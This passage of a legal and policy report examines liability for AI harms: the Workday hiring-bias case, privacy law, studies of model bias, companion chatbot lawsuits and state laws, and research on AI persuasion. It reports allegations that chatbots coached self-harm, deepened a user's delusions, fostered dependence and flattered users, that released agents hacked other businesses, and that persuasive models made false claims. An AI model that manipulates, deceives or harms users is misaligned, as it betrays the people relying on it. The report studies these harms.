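The leading case on how far liability extends beyond the employer concerns Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. The rejections often came within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race.

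Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He named no employer as a defendant. Each employer had rejected him separately, but all of them used Workday's software.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer, Mobley had not alleged enough facts to show that Workday was an employment agency. He filed again, adding the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. In July 2024 Lin again rejected the employment agency theory because, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the complaint did not show Workday recruiting or soliciting candidates. But she allowed the agent theory because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday part of their traditional job of deciding whom to reject and whom to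 interview. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports her reasoning that an employer should not be able to escape liability by handing hiring to a third party.

Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product only carries out the employer's instruction. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims.

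In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide opt-in collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low. The applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, but they all challenged the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 Lin added two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought.

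Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination act does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected it in March 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June she allowed a disability claim based on the treatment of gaps in employment history. She also held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. That reasoning could matter to several frontier developers based in California, but only if the state's law binds them. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, so no higher court has yet ruled on the agent theory in this case.

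In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the features, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says most people in the collective have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

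One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds, because rejection is the normal result of a job application. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. To find out whether the features discriminate, someone would have to compare how often members of each group pass the screen.

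That comparison is difficult to make for the age claim. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. A vendor that does not record a protected trait can truthfully say that its software does not use that trait, but the lack of records also makes a disparity harder to prove.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. In 2024 Judge Lin decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The case shows that a vendor may have to spend years defending itself against claims that it acted as an employer's agent, but not yet that applicants can win such claims.

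### Why the vendor is easier to reach than the developer

Chang supports the agent theory and explains it through the common law of agency. An agent acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, and both must consent. Control is hard to show with hiring software because the employer can't inspect how the software scores people. Chang answers that the employer keeps a right of control, even if unused, because it can reconfigure the tool, override a result or cancel the contract.

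The same reasoning mostly fails for the developer of the underlying model. The retailer has no agreement with the developer and cannot give it instructions. The vendor can, but its instructions to a general-purpose model resemble any other customer's. The developer's terms may also prohibit the use. For example, OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A developer could cite such a term as evidence that it never agreed to reject applicants on anyone's behalf.

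A plaintiff could reply that agency law recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the work it has taken on. If the vendor sends each résumé to the developer's servers and passes the score straight back to the retailer, the developer's model largely determines the result. Chang's test also partly supports this argument, because liability under it depends in part on how much weight a company's output carries in the decision. But it also depends on delegation, and the retailer delegated the screening to the vendor. A court that followed Chang would have to choose which factor matters more when the employer hired one company but another company's model produces the score.

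Chang concludes that a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is not an agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the two have no relationship. He reaches a similar conclusion about *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT answered a journalist with false statements about a man. The journalist recognised that they were false within about 90 minutes and, in Chang's view, had kept the power to decide what to believe.

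Human review could also protect vendors. Chang says the software is only a tool if a recruiter really considers each candidate, but the vendor is an agent if the recruiter almost always follows the software's recommendation. A recruiter's signature on a rejection is poor evidence that the recruiter made the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose among job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the time.

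In January 2026 applicants sued Eightfold AI, a recruitment software company, under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs companies that compile reports on people for others to use. They allege that Eightfold ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success" using information it had gathered without their knowledge. Suing under this act avoids the question of agency, but the act fits a company that compiles profiles of applicants better than one that supplies a general model. It also mainly concerns accuracy and disclosure rather than equal treatment.

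A developer can become liable under civil rights law by taking on another role. A developer that screens its own job applicants is an employer, and one that sold its own screening service would be in Workday's position. If it ran a service that matched workers with jobs, it could be an employment agency. None of these roles creates a general duty to check the models it sells to others.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) think lawmakers should be wary of creating such a duty. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, they argue that rules aimed at a general-purpose model will be broad but shallow. The same model may screen tenants, write children's stories and check computer code, and these uses share few risks that a regulator could measure in the model alone. They recommend regulating uses and effects. This is a good argument against requiring a developer to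 certify that its model is fair for every purpose, but a much weaker one against requiring it to test a few common, well-defined uses, such as ranking résumés.

### Controllers, processors and public data

Privacy law seems more likely to reach developers, because they handle enormous amounts of personal information themselves. Brennen and colleagues count more than 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws. Most of these laws distinguish a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

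A developer that collects text to train a model is a controller because it decides why the data is used. But state laws generally do not count publicly available information as personal data. Virginia's law excludes information that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available to the general public through widely distributed media. It also excludes information that people disclosed themselves, unless they restricted it to a specific audience. A woman who wrote about her depression on a public blog would probably have no claim under that law if a developer trained a model on the post. The law could still cover her private conversations with the developer's chatbot.

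When a business sends personal data to a finished model, the developer's role changes. In the hiring example, the retailer would be the controller of the résumés, the vendor would be its processor, and the developer would be a subcontractor. The developer would have to protect the data and follow instructions, while the retailer would owe the main duties to the people concerned. If the developer used the résumés to train its next model for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use.

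Outside California, these laws would usually give the applicant no rights even against the retailer, because most exclude people acting as employees or job applicants. Most also leave enforcement to the state attorney general. A developer could also follow every rule on collecting and securing data and still sell a model that ranks women below equally qualified men.

### European data protection

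The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also distinguishes controllers from processors, but it has no general exemption for public data. A developer that copies a public blog post containing personal information needs a legal basis for doing so.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous must show that the chance of identifying the people in the training data, or of extracting their data by querying the model, is insignificant. If it can't, the GDPR may continue to apply to the model itself.

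The opinion does allow developers to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. A developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that pursuing it requires the personal data, and weigh it against people's rights. In weighing them, the developer must consider whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Posting something publicly is relevant to that question but does not settle it.

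A developer that trained its model unlawfully can face a fine or an order to delete data. If lesser measures are not enough, a regulator may order it to delete the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should also check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully, which gives the company a reason to ask about the developer's data. American state privacy laws mostly give it no such reason.

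Privacy regulators have acted against developers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month, until OpenAI published more information about its use of data and let people object to the use of their data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI contested the fine in court. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over the training of the model Grok, and the social network X agreed to stop using certain public posts by European users. Regulators and campaigners do not always win such disputes. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

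European law therefore treats the developer as a responsible party during training, which American law often does not. But the opinion is about personal data, and complying with it would not show that a model treats job applicants equally.

### Whether bias comes from the model or its use

The lack of a legal duty on developers would matter less if bias came entirely from how employers and lenders use a model. Researchers usually check this by assigning names at random and comparing the model's scores. Any consistent difference between names must then come from the model's response to them.

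In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 361,000 randomised résumés to score. The models tended to score women higher than otherwise similar men, and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by about one to three percentage points.

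A small gap in selection rates is hard for a single employer to notice. If a model selected 30 per cent of one group for interview and 28 per cent of another, an employer with 200 applicants from each would see a difference of about four people, which could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates, about 93 per cent, would also be far above the traditional four-fifths warning line. With 100,000 applicants from each group, the second group would get 2,000 fewer interviews. A developer or large vendor could see such a pattern more easily than a single employer.

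*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows how a model and the way it is used can together produce bias. The study covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. In simple hiring prompts, an instruction not to discriminate largely prevented bias. Such instructions no longer worked reliably when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an order to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared in interview rates. In every model where gaps arose, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

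The employer's prompt had triggered the bias, but the effective remedy was to change the model itself. The researchers found patterns in the open-weight models' internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex. Neutralising these patterns reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below one.

A study of lending gives more support to the case for relying on deployers. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took real loan data and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Telling the model to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. A lender could add that instruction itself, although the hiring experiment suggests it might not work as well in a more realistic prompt.

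Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The direction of the bias also varies between studies, so predictions about whom a new model will disadvantage are unreliable. Together, the studies are still good evidence that a model can introduce a tendency to discriminate into a customer's product, and that the customer's prompt can strengthen, weaken or reverse that tendency.

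### What deployers can see and change

Defenders of the narrow position can answer that deployers are able to protect themselves by testing a model before using it, refusing to buy a bad one and demanding promises in the contract.

Testing is the strongest part of this reply. Most customers reach a frontier model through an interface that accepts and returns text, which is all the name-swapping test needs. A vendor can run the test on thousands of invented résumés at little cost, using its own prompt and cut-off. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task against which to judge it, and that scores on standard benchmarks are often poor predictors of how it will do at a particular job. Because the vendor knows the job, it may learn more from its own test than from the developer's published results.

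But a name swap reveals only the bias the vendor tests for. It would miss the hiring example's penalty for gaps in work history. To find that, the vendor would need résumés that reflect how men's and women's careers differ. The vendor also cannot inspect the training data through the interface to learn where the penalty came from, or edit the model's internal calculations to remove it.

Federal law also limits how employers can correct a biased tool. Title VII forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer that discovered its tool was marking down Black applicants could not add five points to each of their scores. It would have to change the prompt or the model, or stop using the tool.

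Switching to a competitor's model helps only if that model is less biased, and in the 2025 hiring experiment the bias ran in the same direction in every model where it appeared. Contracts may help some buyers. Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the risk through indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), and Workday already negotiates these with its customers. A small vendor has little bargaining power against a frontier developer, so it might more realistically ask for test results and notice of changes than for an indemnity. It would need these because it has to repeat its own tests whenever the developer retires the version it checked.

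An employer with skilled engineers could avoid some of these limits by running an open-weight model and altering its internal calculations, as the researchers did. But under Chang's account of agency, only the employer would then be responsible for the results.

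## Companion chatbot laws

Since May 2025, about a dozen states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship with a user. These laws are the best evidence that legislatures can address a harm of frontier models short of catastrophe in a separate statute. The developer of the model often runs the chatbot itself, so a law on the product binds the developer too, whereas in hiring an employer and often a vendor stand between the developer and the applicant.

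### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that her son had become harmfully dependent on the chatbot. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, explains that the court let her negligence claim proceed because the developers had allegedly known of the risks when they released the product. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care.

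Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death at 16. Their case differs from Garcia's because Character.AI sold companionship, whereas Raine had first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry. It required only answers and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

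The lawsuits have since multiplied, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Some plaintiffs are adults, including a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a suit against Google over Gemini, its general assistant, which a 13-year-old used on a laptop from her school.

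In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states rely on ordinary consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT coaches people to harm themselves and others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. In the same complaints, they accuse the company of releasing agents that hacked into other businesses, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

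OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the new version and found that some protections did not work as intended.

These suits give some support to the claim that older laws already cover such harms. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026, but the state's attorney general could still sue. However, the states have only made allegations so far, and a court may find that some of the conduct was neither deceptive nor unfair.

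### How common the harm is

Lawsuits can show what may have happened to particular people, but not how often it happens. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was around 1.2 million people a week. The figure counts all users who showed these signs, so it does not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

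*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early experiment on dependence. For four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to text or one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence than open-ended ones. If that result holds up, a law that covers only products built for intimacy will miss some of the dependence.

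In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. Clinicians rated 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 answers in total. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. But in the middle categories, the chatbots were about as likely to answer a riskier question as a safer one.

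Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies. The second study also used single questions, while the deaths followed months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable over long exchanges, so single-question tests are a poor guide to the danger the lawsuits describe.

### The first laws in New York and California

New York passed the first companion chatbot law in May 2025, and it took effect that November (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). Providers of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and refer those users to a crisis service. They must also tell every user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The opening notice is required at most once a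 day. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025, two weeks after SB 53, and SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator cannot offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that the chatbot is artificial.

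Users the operator knows are minors get more protection. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets injured users sue. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $1,000 minimum makes smaller claims more practical because a person who suffered modest distress does not have to prove its exact value.

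The reporting duty is weaker. From July 1, 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The July 2025 version of the bill, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, also required them to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide and to submit to regular outside audits. The final law requires neither. The reports will therefore not show whether a high number of referrals means that many users were in danger or that the detection software worked well.

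### The stricter laws of 2026

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a tougher bill by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, on the day he signed SB 243. Parts of AB 1064 returned in SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Raine. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

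Adam's Law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires more than notices. An operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures that reasonably mitigate them. SB 53 sets no such standard for catastrophic risks.

If an operator admits children, it must also:

- turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications by default, with some allowance for memory at 16 and over;
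- limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering a child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support;
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

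Operators must determine users' ages, mainly from signals that phones and app stores supply, or give everyone the protections for children. Large operators need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that deliberately left the daily limit off for 10,000 children could face up to $150 million in penalties, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Children and parents can sue over actual harm, but only if the operator violated certain duties, such as those covering the crisis protocol or the limits on what the chatbot may say. They cannot sue merely because the operator skipped the risk assessment.

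Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The text does not delay the repeal, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties do not begin until July 1. For those six months, California operators may have fewer statutory duties towards children than they have now.

Governor Hochul signed New York's second companion chatbot law on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans operators from offering minors 12 "unsafe" features, including simulated emotions, flattery, secrecy and outputs that promote self-harm. Operators must check the ages of all users before offering any of these features. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

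Other states have mostly combined notices, crisis protocols and protections for minors. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026, some governed by Republicans, including Georgia, Iowa and Nebraska, and others by Democrats. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols for eating disorders as well as suicide, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon bars chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Both states let injured users sue.

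| Law | Users protected | Main duties | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Everyone | Self-harm protocol; regular notices | Attorney General | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Everyone, with extra duties to known minors | Self-harm protocol; disclosure; annual reports | Private lawsuits | January 1, 2026; reports from July 1, 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Everyone, with extra duties to minors | Self-harm protocol; reminders; limits on manipulation | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits | January 1, 2027 |
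| Adam's Law | Children | Risk assessment, mitigation, time limits, audits | Public prosecutors; private lawsuits for actual harm | Mostly July 1, 2027 |
| New York, 2026 | Minors | Ban on 12 features; age checks | Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |

Congress has been slower than the states. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors. A year later, LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

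### Whether a general assistant is a companion

These duties apply only if a product meets the law's definition. Suppose a 16-year-old starts using a general assistant for chemistry homework. Within a few weeks he is talking to it most nights about being lonely. The assistant remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly, but it never brings up his feelings unless he does.

California's definition probably covers the boy's assistant. SB 243 applies to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Adam's Law uses the same definition. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) concludes that many general-purpose models fall within it because it depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service,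 productivity or technical assistance, but the boy's assistant plainly has other uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is more cautious and predicts continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products. An operator could argue that answering questions politely does not meet a social need, but that would be hard to argue about a product that someone confides in every night.

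New York's first law probably does not cover the assistant in the example. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, and they must remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The assistant does the first and third but not the second. A developer could therefore avoid the duty to detect suicidal users by removing unprompted emotional questions, even though this would not make a suicidal user any safer. The law also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

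New York's second law has the opposite problem. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, and it exempts research or technical tools only if they cannot respond on other subjects. The law covers the boy's assistant once the operator knows his age.

But rules written for companion chatbots are an awkward fit for tutoring chatbots. The law forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, so a student who mentioned his dyslexia on Monday might have to explain it again on Tuesday. The chatbot also may not present outputs as its personal opinions, which could make it risky to tell a student which of two drafts is better. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of the bill, warned that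 companies might withdraw educational tools that poorer students rely on. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

If the lonely user were 35, he would have much less protection. California's self-harm protocol would still protect him. New York's first law probably would not cover his assistant, and its second would not restrict how the assistant behaved once the operator had established that he was an adult. Neither state's law specifically addresses a chatbot that strengthens an adult's delusions without any mention of self-harm, which is part of what the man with bipolar disorder alleges.

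The laws also bind whoever provides the chatbot, known as the operator. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but if a small company builds a companion app on a frontier developer's model, the small company is the operator and the developer generally has no duties under these laws. The same gap exists in hiring, though it matters less here because so many people use the developers' own chatbots.

### What the laws suggest about other harms

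The speed of companion chatbot legislation supports the narrow position. New York passed a law about 15 months after Setzer's death, and California did so within two years. Adam's Law then required some frontier developers to assess and reduce a risk before release, without changing SB 53's definition of catastrophe. The law is stricter than SB 53 in several respects.

Supporters of the broad position can answer that few harms have such visible victims. Raine's parents campaigned for the law that bears his name. At the New York signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A one-point difference in interview rates has no identifiable victim to name a law after. The chatbot laws also mainly protect children, a cause that legislators of both parties will readily vote for.

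Compliance costs may explain the difference just as well as sympathy does. Bauer-Kahan's failed discrimination bill, AB 1018, would have covered much of the state's economy. Adam's Law, which she also worked on, mainly affects chatbot companies. It exempts colleges that offer chatbots only for education and employers that offer them only to staff. If cost was decisive, a duty to address bias that applied only to a few developers might pass too.

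Adam's Law requires operators to assess certain harms before release, including "adverse discrimination in violation of state or federal law" and highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy. California's legislators thus gave some frontier developers a small pre-release duty that covers rights harms, and they avoided writing a new definition of discrimination by referring to existing law.

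The same wording limits the duty to harm from a child's use of a companion chatbot, so it would not help a job applicant. The duty also covers discrimination only if another law makes it unlawful. If no such law applies to the developer or the setting, a biased answer may not count as a covered harm, however unequal its effects.

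## Mass persuasion and manipulation

Identifiable victims helped bring about the companion chatbot laws. Political persuasion lacks such victims, so it is a harder test of the claim that other laws cover what catastrophe statutes omit.

CBS News reports that midterm campaigns have already used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to change their minds, in thousands of conversations a day (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Voters also ask general assistants for advice. McQue reports that these assistants got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

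### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to influence what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and lets the person weigh the case. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. On these definitions, manipulation is a wrong even if it fails or leads someone to a good decision.

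Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a proposed rent cap. If the chatbot says it favours the cap and gives accurate evidence on both sides, it is using rational persuasion.

An accurate but one-sided answer is harder to classify. Few people would call it manipulation when a campaign volunteer gives only the evidence for her side, because the listener knows whom she works for. A user who takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser doesn't have that warning. Whether the answer is fair advocacy or manipulation can therefore depend on whether the user is told the chatbot's aim.

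A chatbot's false claim that homelessness fell in every city with a rent cap is deceptive if someone designed it to mislead. If the model made a mistake, the user ends up with the same false belief, but it is doubtful that anyone deceived her. American consumer law mostly avoids this question because it can find that a company deceived its customers even if the company didn't intend to.

A chatbot can manipulate someone through flattery without saying anything false about the subject. It might tell a lonely user that she understands housing better than her friends do, and that people as caring as she is support a rent cap. This gives her no reason to think the cap would work. It influences her through her wish for company and approval, and companion chatbot laws address that kind of influence mainly for children.

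### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on the subject appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models.

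Several things made the models more persuasive:

- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points.
- **Instructions.** Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.
- **Training.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade best, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models and less for commercial ones.
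- **Personal information.** Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points, so privacy rules against political profiling would remove little of the effect.

The training result complicates the case for regulating persuasion through a frontier statute. The reply-choosing method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Llama 3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, so a duty limited to frontier models would not cover it. The better reason to regulate large developers is that they run the assistants people already consult.

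Making chatbots more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong.

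The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of false claims did. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than the truth. A law against false statements might therefore make chatbots more honest without making them much less persuasive.

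### Elections, expert persuaders and real actions

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that preferences shifted two to three points towards the chatbot's candidate, more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect was strongest among people who had opposed that candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift exceeded ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views.

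Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. A developer could therefore unintentionally mislead one side's voters more than the other's.

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. The debaters still lost after practising against the AI, but they matched it when the researchers limited its messages to human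 length and speed. The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it said, since the unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12.

Whether participants felt a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

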